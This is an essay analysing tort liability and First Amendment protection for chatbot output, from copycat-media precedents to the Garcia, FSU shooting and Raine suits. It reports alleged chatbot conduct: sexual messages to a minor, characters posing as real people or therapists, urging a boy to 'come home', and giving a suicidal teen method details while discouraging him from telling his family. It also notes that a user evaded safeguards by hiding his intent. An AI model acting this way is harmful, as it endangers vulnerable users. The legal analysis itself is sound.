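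In *McCollum v. CBS, Inc.* (1988), the California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of the parents' suit on two independent grounds. First, the First Amendment protected the songs because the lyrics contained no command to do anything at any particular time, and Osbourne was free to express the view that suicide is acceptable. Second, even without the First Amendment, Osbourne owed no duty of care. The judges required a very high degree of foreseeability before they would restrict art, but he had recorded the songs years earlier and there had been "no dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of, particular listeners". The parents also relied on California's law against aiding or encouraging suicide, but the judges held that it required a specific intent that John die and direct participation in bringing about his death.

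Two families in Georgia later sued Osbourne over their sons' suicides and also lost. The U.S. Supreme Court let those rulings stand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *POP/ROCK* (1992). A legal blog hosted by Reason describes other suits over children who were hurt or killed copying stunts from *The Mickey Mouse Club* and *The Tonight Show*. Those suits failed on the same First Amendment reasoning.

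In *James v. Meow Media*, the parents of three girls killed at a Kentucky high school in 1997 sued over the games, film and websites that the 14-year-old killer had used. They named 21 media companies, as Walsh (2003) reports in *High Court Declines Kentucky Case Blaming School Violence on Media*. The Sixth Circuit found the boy's reaction "too idiosyncratic" for the companies to have anticipated, because millions of people play such games and hardly any commit murder. It had reached a similar result in 1990 in a suit that blamed a suicide on the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, reasoning that the game's maker could not be expected to check every player's mental condition.

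The judges admitted that their conclusion seemed "little more than an assertion", because experts could plausibly explain how violent media might affect an unstable teenager. They therefore also relied on policy. People can ordinarily assume that others will not commit crimes, and holding a publisher liable would suggest that the criminal was not fully responsible. In every contrary case the judges could find, the defendant had known that a particular person was likely to use what it supplied to commit a crime, whereas the game companies did not know the boy existed.

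The judges did not decide the First Amendment question, but they doubted that the parents could meet the incitement test. The parents argued that the games had gradually worn down the boy's discomfort with violence, and the judges called this a "glacial process" far from imminent. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2003.

### A radio contest and a murder manual

The claimants in several of these cases relied on *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.*, a 1975 California Supreme Court decision. In July 1970, KHJ, the Los Angeles radio station with the largest teenage audience, sent a disc jockey driving around the city and broadcast his next destination. The first listener to reach him and meet a condition won a cash prize. Two teenagers who had arrived too late at one stop followed his car toward the next at up to 80 miles an hour, and one of them forced another car off the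 road, killing its driver.

A jury awarded the dead man's family $300,000 against the station and the older teenager, and the state's highest court unanimously upheld the station's liability. KHJ argued that nobody has a general duty to control what other people do. The court replied that this rule protects people who fail to help, but the station had created the danger. The disc jockey had noticed cars following him from stop to stop, and the station could have entertained its listeners with a safer contest. The lack of earlier injuries did not matter, the court said, because otherwise a first victim could never recover damages. It briefly rejected the First Amendment defense, saying that the amendment does not permit someone to injure people merely because they used words instead of acts.

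Read literally, that sentence would have made NBC and *Hustler* liable too, so later judges limited the decision to its facts. In *Olivia N.*, the California Court of Appeal said that KHJ had urged its listeners to do something inherently dangerous, while the film had not urged viewers to do anything. The Fifth Circuit complained that the decision did not explain how to separate dangerous ideas from dangerous speech, and noted that the broadcasts were only a promotion for the station. In *McCollum*, the California Court of Appeal thought the repeated live announcements came close to incitement.

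The Fourth Circuit's *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997) is the main exception for a published work. Lawrence Horn hired James Perry to kill Horn's former wife and their disabled eight-year-old son, because Horn stood to receive $2 million held in trust for the boy. Perry killed both of them and the boy's nurse, following many of the instructions in *Hit Man*, a 130-page manual. The victims' families sued the publisher, Paladin, for aiding and abetting the murders.

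For the purposes of the case, Paladin agreed to facts that would make it liable unless the First Amendment protected it completely. One of these, according to Oxford University Press' *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, was that it intended the book as a training manual for professional murderers. The trial judge accepted the constitutional defense, but the appeals court reversed, distinguishing abstract advocacy of crime from preparing someone to commit it. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear Paladin's appeal. The publisher settled in 1999, before any trial.

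*Rice* shows that addressing the public does not always protect a speaker from liability, but the ruling is hard to apply to other publishers because few would concede that they meant to help murderers. The appeals court itself expected that claimants in copycat cases would almost never be able to prove that a broadcaster had that intention.

### Encouraging one person to die

Conrad Roy, 18, died by suicide in Massachusetts in July 2014. He and Michelle Carter, 17, had communicated mostly by phone and text message during their relationship. She knew he was depressed and had already attempted suicide, and in the weeks before his death she repeatedly pressed him to kill himself. On the night he died, he became frightened and stopped partway. Carter did not call for help, and she later texted a friend that she had ordered him over the phone to continue.

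Massachusetts had no law against encouraging suicide, so prosecutors charged Carter with involuntary manslaughter, which requires wanton or reckless conduct that causes a death. The judge, who tried the case without a jury, found that she caused Roy's death by ordering him to resume his suicide attempt after he had stopped, and then failing to get help. He did not convict her over the weeks of earlier messages because he reasoned that Roy had broken the chain of causation by stopping. He sentenced her to two and a half years, of which she had to serve 15 months.

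In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), Massachusetts's highest court upheld Carter's manslaughter conviction, holding that the First Amendment did not protect her words because they were integral to a crime. Her lawyers objected that there was no crime apart from the words. The court answered that the manslaughter law applies to any reckless killing and does not single out speech. In an earlier ruling, the court had also stressed that she had overcome the will of a vulnerable young man, and it distinguished the case from comforting a terminally ill adult who faces an end-of-life decision.

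Much of the manslaughter case against Michelle Carter depended on one unrecorded phone call with Conrad Roy, and the main evidence of what she said was her own text to a friend. Roy's mother also sued Carter for wrongful death, but that suit ended in 2019 without a ruling on whether Carter was liable.

Minnesota's highest court protected more speech in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014). William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse, looked for suicidal people online and pretended to be a sympathetic young woman who also wanted to die. A man in England and a student in Canada killed themselves after corresponding with him. A trial judge convicted him under a state law against intentionally advising, encouraging or assisting a suicide.

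The court struck down the bans on advising and encouraging. Suicide is not a crime in Minnesota, so encouraging it was neither incitement to lawless action nor speech integral to a crime. The bans could also reach someone who merely expressed a general view that suicide is acceptable. The court kept the ban on assisting and held that words alone can violate it if they give a particular person what that person needs to carry out the act. It sent the case back because the trial judge had not decided whether Melchert-Dinkel's messages amounted to assistance. In the end, only his conviction for the death in England stood.

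Minnesota's judges reviewed a statute aimed at speech, while those in Massachusetts reviewed a general law of homicide, so they decided different questions. Still, Carter would have had a much better defense under Minnesota's reasoning if prosecutors had accused her only of encouragement. But giving a practical answer to a suicidal person's question could count as assistance in Minnesota, even if the speaker never urged anything. The law in England and Wales does not distinguish between encouragement and assistance. The Suicide Act 1961, as amended in 2009, makes it a crime to do something capable of encouraging or assisting suicide if the person intends to encourage or assist it, even with no particular listener in mind.

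These decisions also leave unclear whether incitement covers suicide. In *McCollum*, the court applied the *Brandenburg* test as though suicide were lawless action. The Fifth Circuit declined to decide whether the test covers only crimes, and Minnesota's court thought encouraging suicide fell outside it. If incitement does not cover lawful acts such as suicide, a family cannot use it to overcome the speech's protection, however direct and immediate the urging was.

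### A duty to protect someone from danger

A speaker may also learn that someone is in danger and do nothing. People usually have no legal duty to protect strangers, but there are exceptions for special relationships, such as the one between a jailer and a prisoner.

*Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) extended this idea to therapists. A patient at a university clinic told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her. The psychologist had the campus police detain him, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman or her family, and the patient killed her in October 1969. California's highest court held that therapists who know, or by the standards of their profession should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to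 protect that person, which might mean warning the victim or calling the police. The campus police did not share this duty because it came from the therapist's relationship with the patient, and they had no such relationship.

California's legislature later limited the duty to cases where a patient communicates a serious threat against an identifiable victim. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the state's courts refused to make therapists warn a patient's family about a risk of suicide, although a therapist who treats a suicidal patient carelessly can still be liable for malpractice. The Sixth Circuit described *Tarasoff* as a rule that some states apply to particular professions. *Tarasoff*'s reasoning now matters for the suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The complaint alleges that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert a human when a user's plans pointed to imminent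 violence (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*).

The same California court refused to impose a comparable duty on pastors in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, 24, had received counseling from the church's pastors. He attempted suicide in March 1979 and died by suicide about three weeks later. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist.

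The court held that counselors who are not therapists have no general duty to prevent suicide. Earlier California cases had imposed such a duty on hospitals, which control a patient's surroundings, but the pastors had no such control. Their ability to foresee the danger was not enough to create a duty. The judges also worried that a duty would discourage people from offering counseling and deter those in distress from seeking it. Nally had seen several doctors, and his parents already knew about his attempt. Two of the judges thought the pastors had a limited duty to advise him to get medical help, but saw no evidence that they had breached it.

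*Nally* helps a company accused only of failing to intervene. It helps much less if the chatbot's replies made the user's condition worse, because the case then resembles *Weirum*, where the defendant had created the danger. A single complaint can make both accusations, and a judge may have to separate them message by message.

### What a long private conversation has in common with these cases

| Feature | Where it mattered | In a private, responsive, months-long chatbot conversation |
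|---|---|---|
| Live exchange with a particular listener | Missing in *McCollum*, present in *Carter* | Present |
| Knowledge of that person's condition | Missing in *James*, present in *Carter* and *Melchert-Dinkel* | Often in the messages, but perhaps unknown to any employee |
| Urging or practical help | Present in *Weirum* (urging) and *Rice* (instructions), missing in *Olivia N.* | Depends on the replies |
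| Intent that the harm should follow | Conceded in *Rice*, missing in *McCollum* | Hard to attribute to anyone |
| Words close in time to the act | Decisive in *Carter*, missing in *James* | Possible in the last messages, unlikely in the earlier ones |
| Professional care or control | Present in *Tarasoff*, missing in *Nally* | Usually missing |

Rinkerman notes that Character Technologies, the company behind Character AI, asked the court to dismiss Megan Garcia's suit, comparing it to failed suits over music, films, television and games. FIRE (2025) supported the company in a brief that cites *Olivia N.* and *Zamora v. CBS* (1979), in which a boy who had killed a neighbor blamed an addiction to television violence. FIRE argues that interactive stories are nothing new and warns that liability would force developers to limit every chatbot to bland ideas fit for the most sensitive people in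 society.

The comparison is weakest on duty. Osbourne could not have known that John McCollum was listening, and he could not have changed the song for him. A chatbot generates each reply in response to one user's messages, which may include repeated statements about suicide. The judges in *McCollum* noted that their case involved no live interaction. This gives claimants a good argument but not a precedent, because the judges did not have to decide whether a speaker who interacts with a listener owes a duty.

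The concern that liability would make speech bland is also weaker here, because a company could have its chatbot answer a suicidal user differently without taking anything away from other users. But the software will sometimes misjudge who is at risk, and a cautious company may then refuse a novelist or a grieving parent along with the people it wants to protect.

Companies have a stronger argument about intent. Carter and Melchert-Dinkel were people whose state of mind a court could judge. No one at a chatbot company normally wants a user to die, and the staff may never have seen the conversation. If the First Amendment requires intent, as it does for incitement, most families who sue will lose. But if negligence or recklessness is enough, families can rely on what the company knew about its product in general, such as from test results or earlier complaints.

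A long conversation can help either side. Months of messages give the company more chances to detect that a user is in danger, which makes the harm easier to foresee. But a family's claim that the chatbot slowly changed the user's outlook resembles the theory that failed in *James*. In *Carter*, the judge based the conviction on what Carter said, and then failed to do, after Roy interrupted his suicide attempt, rather than on the weeks of pressure before it.

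## Is chatbot output protected speech?

In a suit over a chatbot's output, a judge may first have to decide whether the words are speech at all, because no person chose them. That question didn't arise in the suits over *Born Innocent* and Ozzy Osbourne's records, where nobody doubted that films and songs were speech and the judges only had to decide how far the First Amendment protected them. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised it in Florida, but a federal trial judge declined to settle it in 2025, and the parties ended the case before an appeals court could. Suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University have now raised it again.

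### What Megan Garcia alleged

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he died by suicide. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, Garcia said in court filings that he mainly used Character AI to talk with characters resembling those in *Game of Thrones*. She said the characters sent him sexually exploitative and abusive messages, and that he became anxious and depressed. He allegedly grew addicted to the app and fell in love with one character, a queen. In their last exchange, the chatbot asked him to come home to it. He asked what would happen if he came home right away, and the chatbot urged him to do so. He killed himself moments later. The chatbot's messages in that exchange did not mention death, so their effect depended largely on how a boy in his condition would have understood them.

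Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders were former Google engineers, and Google later rehired them in a deal that also gave it a license to the startup's technology. A Google spokesperson said that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had not designed or managed the app (Claims Journal, 2025).

In January 2025 Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss every claim on First Amendment grounds. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company compared the suit to the failed cases against other media and argued that a victory for Garcia would violate other users' rights, partly because she wanted an order that would change how the chatbots worked.

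Character AI relied on its users' right to receive speech "regardless of its source" and said little about its own right to speak. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman sees a tactical reason for this. A company that never claims to publish the output can still deny being the publisher if someone sues it for defamation. But Goldman thinks the company also gave up some of its best arguments and left the judge unsure who was supposed to be speaking.

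Garcia replied that the First Amendment protects speech, not predictive text. She argued that even if the output were speech, the amendment would not protect output this harmful, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025).

### The order of May 21, 2025

Judge Anne Conway accepted part of the company's argument. She found that users have a right to receive the chatbots' "speech" and that Character Technologies could assert that right for them, the Free Speech Center reported. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech".

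The defendants had compared the app to video games. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court treated video games as speech when it struck down California's ban on selling violent ones to minors. Conway thought the defendants had not explained how chatbots were similar to games. She also discussed the test for expressive conduct, such as burning a flag, in which courts consider whether someone intended to convey a message.

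The judge in Garcia's lawsuit against Character AI declined to hold that the chatbot's output is speech, but left the question open. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by lawyers on Garcia's side, announces that the outputs "are not protected speech" because they lack human intention, which was Garcia's argument and not the judge's holding. Goldman expected the defendants to raise the issue again at summary judgment, and was scathing about the judge's reasoning. In Goldman's view, stringing words together is speech, and the judge should have asked who was doing it.

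Nearly all the claims survived. The reasons below come from Goldman's account of the order. That account mentions no ruling on Section 230, which shields online services from liability for content that others provide.

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Goes ahead | The app is a product so far as the claim concerns defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it |
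| Product liability of Google, as maker of a component | Goes ahead | Google allegedly helped build its models into the app |
| Aiding and abetting, against Google | Goes ahead | Google employees' alleged warnings suggest that Google knew the product was defective, and its cloud services met the startup's specific needs |
| Negligence | Goes ahead | By releasing the app, the defendants created a foreseeable risk that they could control |
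| Negligence per se (breach of a statute) | Goes ahead | Neither side had properly argued whether the chats counted as simulated sex with a minor under Florida law |
| Failure to warn | Goes ahead | Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers |
| Deceptive trade practices | Goes ahead | Some characters allegedly insisted they were real people or carried labels such as "Therapist" |
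| Unjust enrichment | Goes ahead | The judge could not yet say that access to the app was adequate payment for Sewell's data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | The conduct was not outrageous, and any such conduct was aimed at Sewell and not his mother |

The claim that failed was intentional infliction of emotional distress, a tort that courts designed for cruelty. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Garcia had not properly alleged outrageous conduct by the defendants. Liability depends on what a person or company did, however shocking the chatbot's messages were, and the defendants had built and released an app. Goldman wished the judge had explained more, because her reasons might have affected other claims. He also asked why she treated the mother separately from the son when Garcia was also suing on behalf of his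 estate.

Some of the defects Garcia alleged, such as a lack of age checks and of tools for reporting problems, did not depend on anything a character said. Conway could therefore treat the app as a product while acknowledging that courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products. Goldman calls the distinction illusory, arguing that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that its design is part of the company's expression. An Illinois federal judge had taken a similar view a month earlier in *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*, a suit over games with allegedly addictive features. The judge, quoted by FIRE, compared banning such features to forbidding authors to end chapters on cliffhangers.

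The line seems easier to draw for some features than others. A court can assess an age check without reading any conversations, but if the alleged defect is that a character declares its love to children, the defect consists of words. Goldman also argued that a missing age check can never be a defect because the First Amendment bars the government from requiring one. That argument was outdated within weeks, when the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic sites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025).

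### The attempt at an early appeal

Defendants in federal court usually have to wait until the end of a case to appeal a refusal to dismiss it. But FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a judge can allow an immediate appeal on a debatable question of law if the answer might significantly speed up the case. Character Technologies and Google both asked for one, and two technology industry groups, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), supported Google's request.

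FIRE argued that whether a model's output is speech is a purely legal question, and that an early mistake could last for decades. Its example was *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), in which an appeals court first interpreted Section 230. Hundreds of courts then followed that interpretation, and the Supreme Court has never replaced it. Two digital rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also asked for an appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), but took no position on who should win.

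Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal in July 2025. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would go forward even if the appeals court reversed her, and that the court would have to analyze the factual allegations to review her ruling. The second reason contradicts FIRE's view that the question is purely legal. It is also somewhat persuasive, because whether a reply expresses anyone's choice may depend on how the company trained and instructed the model.

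The parties settled in January 2026, before the judge could revisit the question with evidence. That July, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* still found no definitive guidance from the courts.

### Arguments for protection

Conway wrote in a footnote that a chatbot is not a person and has no rights under the Bill of Rights. FIRE and Goldman objected that nobody had claimed otherwise. The rights in dispute are those of the software's makers and users.

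The argument based on developers' rights starts with the choices they make about what a chatbot says. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation use the example of ELIZA, an early chatbot by Joseph Weizenbaum that followed hand-written rules. If a user mentioned "my mother", ELIZA asked about other family members, but if the user mentioned "my father", it asked about the father. Weizenbaum's assumptions about families shaped those replies, although he could not have known everything the program would generate. Developers now make such choices when they train and fine-tune a model and write long documents about what it should and should not discuss. The two groups compare this to a cable company's choice of channels, which the Supreme Court treated as speech in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), even though the company does not control every program. FIRE also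 cites *Hurley* (1995), in which the Court held that parade organizers express something by deciding who may march.

This argument is most convincing when someone at the company wanted a particular message. The two groups cite a chatbot that brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions; they say programmers at X had told it to. The argument is less convincing for a sentence that nobody wanted. Parade organizers at least know which groups they have admitted, but no employee approved the replies that Sewell received.

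A company that calls the output its own expression also makes it easier for a court to hold it responsible as the speaker. Conversely, treating the defendants as speakers exposed Garcia to the argument that the output was protected speech. Her complaint referred to the defendants' "words, what they said to Sewell through their C.AI product", and FIRE quoted this against her as an admission that people were speaking through the app.

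The argument from users' rights does not require that anyone at the company meant to say anything. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), the law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist and lawyer Peter Henderson thought it probably more important than the argument from creators' rights. They pointed out that users both speak and listen. For example, a user might express themselves by having a chatbot draft a polite email about a neighbor's loud music, much as they might use a typewriter, or try to learn something by asking it to explain a tax rule.

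In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) bases the right to listen on older Supreme Court cases. *Martin v. Struthers* (1943) let householders, not the town, decide which leafleteers could come to the door. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) struck down a law that made people confirm to the post office that they wanted foreign political propaganda. *Lamont* is probably the more useful precedent here, because the Court relied on the recipients' rights, not on any right of a foreign government to send the mail.

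Opponents can answer that humans wrote the propaganda, but a reader's interest in a good explanation of a tax rule hardly depends on who or what produced it. The more troubling objection concerns readers who are not looking for information. Goldman thinks the output is plainly speech, but was extremely uncomfortable celebrating a right to receive it when the listener was a boy who had allegedly become addicted to it and used it to harm himself.

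Barthold and FIRE worry most about what governments could do if chatbot output were not protected speech. Barthold describes officials ordering chatbots not to discuss immigration enforcement or the war in Gaza, and asks readers to imagine a government run by their enemies. FIRE suggests that incumbents might ban AI systems from producing campaign material, which would hurt challengers who can't afford a large staff. Since many people now look things up with AI, such orders could affect what a whole country knows.

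Someone who holds that chatbot output is not speech could reasonably argue that a court can allow a lawsuit over a boy's death and strike down an order to praise the president, because the two are very different. But they would need a separate reason why the First Amendment forbids the order, and the obvious one is the public's right to receive information. A court that accepts that right would have to consider it in Garcia's suit too, because *New York Times v. Sullivan* treats an award of damages as an exercise of state power.

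### Arguments against protection

The main argument against protection is that chatbot output has no speaker. The law professor Peter Salib argued in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that developers build models able to produce almost any statement, so they do not mean to say anything in particular. A user who asks a question is not the speaker of the answer either. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado that supported Garcia, argued similarly that the output lacks human intent and expressive purpose.

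The Columbia Journalism Review column draws the same conclusion from a 2021 article by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who wrote that language models stitch words together without reference to meaning. This adds little to the legal argument, because it concerns whether the model means anything, and the model is not the one claiming rights. Salib's point about developers is harder to answer.

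FIRE replies that developers train and fine-tune a model so that it will produce the kind of output they want. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) relies on *Brown*, where the Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through familiar devices such as characters and dialogue. California had argued that games were different because players take part in the action. The Court answered that children had been choosing their own way through adventure books since at least 1969. But the author of an adventure book has written every page a reader can turn to, while no person wrote the messages Sewell received from the chatbot. *Brown* shows that interactivity does not remove protection, but it leaves open whether a person must have composed the words for them to be protected.

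Conway based her doubts mainly on a concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how large social media platforms remove, rank and label posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for fuller analysis, but the majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards.

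Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed and distinguished two uses of algorithms. If people disapprove of certain content and write an algorithm to find and delete it, she wrote, the algorithm carries out their choice. If they instead "hand the reins" to an AI tool and ask it to remove hateful content, she questioned whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice, and suggested that the constitutional answer might be different. Conway thought Character AI's output resembled the second situation.

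The passage is weak authority because Barrett wrote only for herself, about facts that were not before the Court, and reached no conclusion. AEI adds that she was discussing the removal of other people's posts, while Garcia's suit concerned new text generated by a chatbot. Conway also let the company rely on its users' right to listen, but then tested that claim by asking whether a speaker had made a choice. Barrett's question is a good test when a company claims the output as its own expression, but it does much less to defeat a claim based on users' rights.

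TLPC also drew an analogy with copyright, which does not protect works that no human created. But copyright exists to reward authors, while the First Amendment also protects readers. For example, the government can't ban Shakespeare's plays even though nobody owns the copyright in them.

In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Matthew Bergman, a lawyer who sues on behalf of families, called it repugnant to imagine that a minor has a constitutional right to be groomed by "a mechanistic predator". Courts could agree with him without denying that chatbot output is speech. The law professor Mary Anne Franks said in the same article that speech does not automatically receive constitutional protection. Under *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), states may keep sexual material from minors even if adults have a right to it. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court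 refused to extend that rule to violent games, so the rule would help families more with allegations about sexual messages than with allegations about death.

### What a ruling for protection would change

If a court held that chatbot output is speech, people could still sue over defamation, fraud and true threats, as they already can with other speech. The ruling would mainly change the fault that a claimant has to prove. If a judge had applied the incitement rule from *Olivia N.* to Garcia's negligence claim, Garcia would probably have lost on anything the characters said, because no one at the company intended Sewell to die. She could have argued for a less demanding rule because the messages were private and Sewell was a child. Her claims about age checks, warnings and marketing would have had a better chance.

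A ruling that chatbot output is not speech would not have won the plaintiff the case either, because she would still have had to prove her claims. But after such a ruling, the legislature could make similar cases much easier to win, for example by imposing strict liability for a chatbot's harmful answers.

FIRE argues that the "not speech" position would work against its own supporters, because something that isn't speech cannot defame anyone. This seems to go too far, since a court can find that other people received a false statement that damages someone's reputation without deciding what the First Amendment covers. Claimants might even find it easier to win if chatbot output isn't speech, because requirements such as actual malice come from the First Amendment.

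Courts have applied the First Amendment to some material made with AI. FIRE cites *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal judge in California blocked a law against deceptive AI-generated election content. But that decision is weak evidence about chatbots, because Christopher Kohls had used AI as a tool to express his own message in a parody video of a presidential candidate.

### The Florida State University suits

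The next ruling may come from a case in which the listener allegedly killed other people. In April 2025, a shooting at Florida State University in Tallahassee killed two people and wounded six. Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the shooting, has pleaded not guilty to murder. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued Ikner and OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Her complaint alleges that Ikner asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, and faults OpenAI for not building in a way to alert someone (PBS, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). Florida's attorney general had already announced a criminal investigation in April. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a separate suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

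Joshi's case depends on the conversations as a whole. The complaint, as quoted by News From The States, alleges that together they would have led "any thinking human" to see an imminent plan to harm others, but that ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots". Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) considers each question separately and finds none that should have raised an alarm, since most people who contemplate suicide never shoot anyone, and a student might ask what would follow a campus shooting out of fear of one. An OpenAI spokesperson said that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal. Both readings could be fair, because questions that seem innocent separately can look alarming when the same person has asked all of them.

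In September 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit, arguing that it lacked knowledge and had no duty to warn, Law360 reported. Joshi replied in October that the company could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Later that month, OpenAI sought dismissal of three suits over the shooting. It argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The motions appear to have still been pending in early December.

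Joshi's two accusations against OpenAI raise different problems. The accusation that ChatGPT's answers helped the gunman plan is about information, so OpenAI can compare itself to the publisher of a timetable or a chemistry book. The argument from users' rights is strong here because other people have good reasons to ask the same questions. In *Rice v. Paladin*, the murder-manual case, the publisher lost that kind of protection only after conceding that it meant to help killers.

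The First Amendment defense is weaker against the accusation that OpenAI failed to alert anyone, because that accusation does not concern words that a user had a right to receive. But Joshi must show that OpenAI had a duty to protect strangers from a user, similar to the duty that *Tarasoff* imposed on therapists. If the judge finds no such duty and thinks the gunman's own crime broke the chain of causation, both accusations could fail without a ruling on whether ChatGPT's answers are speech.

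## How do the thresholds apply when a chatbot talks with a suicidal user?

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. Their suit was the first wrongful-death suit over ChatGPT and is now one of 33 suits before the same judge. No jury has heard any of them, so most of what the public knows about Adam's conversations comes from lawyers for the two sides.

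### What the Raines allege

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for Adam's family, says that he began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry and history. By late fall he was writing about loneliness and anxiety, and he told it that the thought of suicide calmed him. From January 2025 it allegedly gave him detailed information about methods. In March he sent it photographs of injuries from suicide attempts. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from letting his family find out, offered to draft a farewell letter, and answered practical questions about his plan in the hours before his death on April 11.

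The lawyers blame decisions by people at OpenAI, not a malfunction. They say ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm when it came out in 2022. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI allegedly replaced the refusals with an instruction to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to leave the conversation. The instructions also told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm. In February 2025, the company allegedly took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. The complaint is not entirely consistent about these rules, because the lawyers later write that the rules required ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm while also assuming that users had good intentions.

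OpenAI's moderation software scored each message for signs of danger. According to the complaint, it flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT had stored Adam's age through its memory feature, and by March he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT. Yet the software scored the last photograph he sent at 0% for self-harm.

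The complaint counts 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT and 213 by Adam, but a reply urging him to call a crisis line would presumably count as a mention, so the totals are weaker evidence than they seem. The complaint also says that OpenAI tracked the crisis "in real-time", but then says that software able to examine whole conversations "would have revealed" the warning signs, which suggests that nobody ran it. A company that had such a tool and didn't use it may have been careless, but it is harder to say that the company knew what the tool would have found.

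The Raines bring seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, one over ChatGPT's design and one over the lack of warnings, and two are for negligence on the same grounds. The fifth is for alleged unfair business practices. The sixth, for wrongful death, covers the parents' own loss. The seventh, a survival action, lets them pursue the claims Adam could have brought if he had lived. The parents want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

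### OpenAI's answer

In its November 2025 response, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, Claims Journal reported. It said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, the company also argued that he had violated its terms of use and repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around its safeguards. The family accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety.

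The referrals are OpenAI's evidence that it took reasonable care. They show that the safeguards worked some of the time, but according to Fortune's (2025) summary of the complaint, ChatGPT often offered no crisis resources. If it gave exactly 100 referrals, each in reply to a different flagged message, 277 flagged messages would be left without one, although the two sides may not be counting the same things. The referrals are better evidence against intent than of reasonable care, much as *Hustler*'s repeated warnings helped it in *Herceg*. A jury could accept that OpenAI wanted Adam to get help and still find that it was careless to let ChatGPT give him practical information afterwards.

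The argument about terms of use is weaker. Under California's product law, manufacturers are expected to allow for foreseeable misuse, and a company can easily foresee that a suicidal teenager will hide his reasons for asking a question. The jury could reduce the damages by Adam's share of the fault, but it would have to judge him by the care expected of someone his age.

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts matter to causation but don't decide it. A defendant who carelessly injures a fragile person is liable even if a sturdier person would have been unharmed. But the Raines must still prove that Adam would probably have lived without the conduct they complain of, and his history makes that harder to prove.

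Outsiders cannot yet check which side's excerpts are more representative, because OpenAI submitted the transcripts to the court under seal. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that such cases involve private information that needs sensitive treatment.

### The coordinated cases

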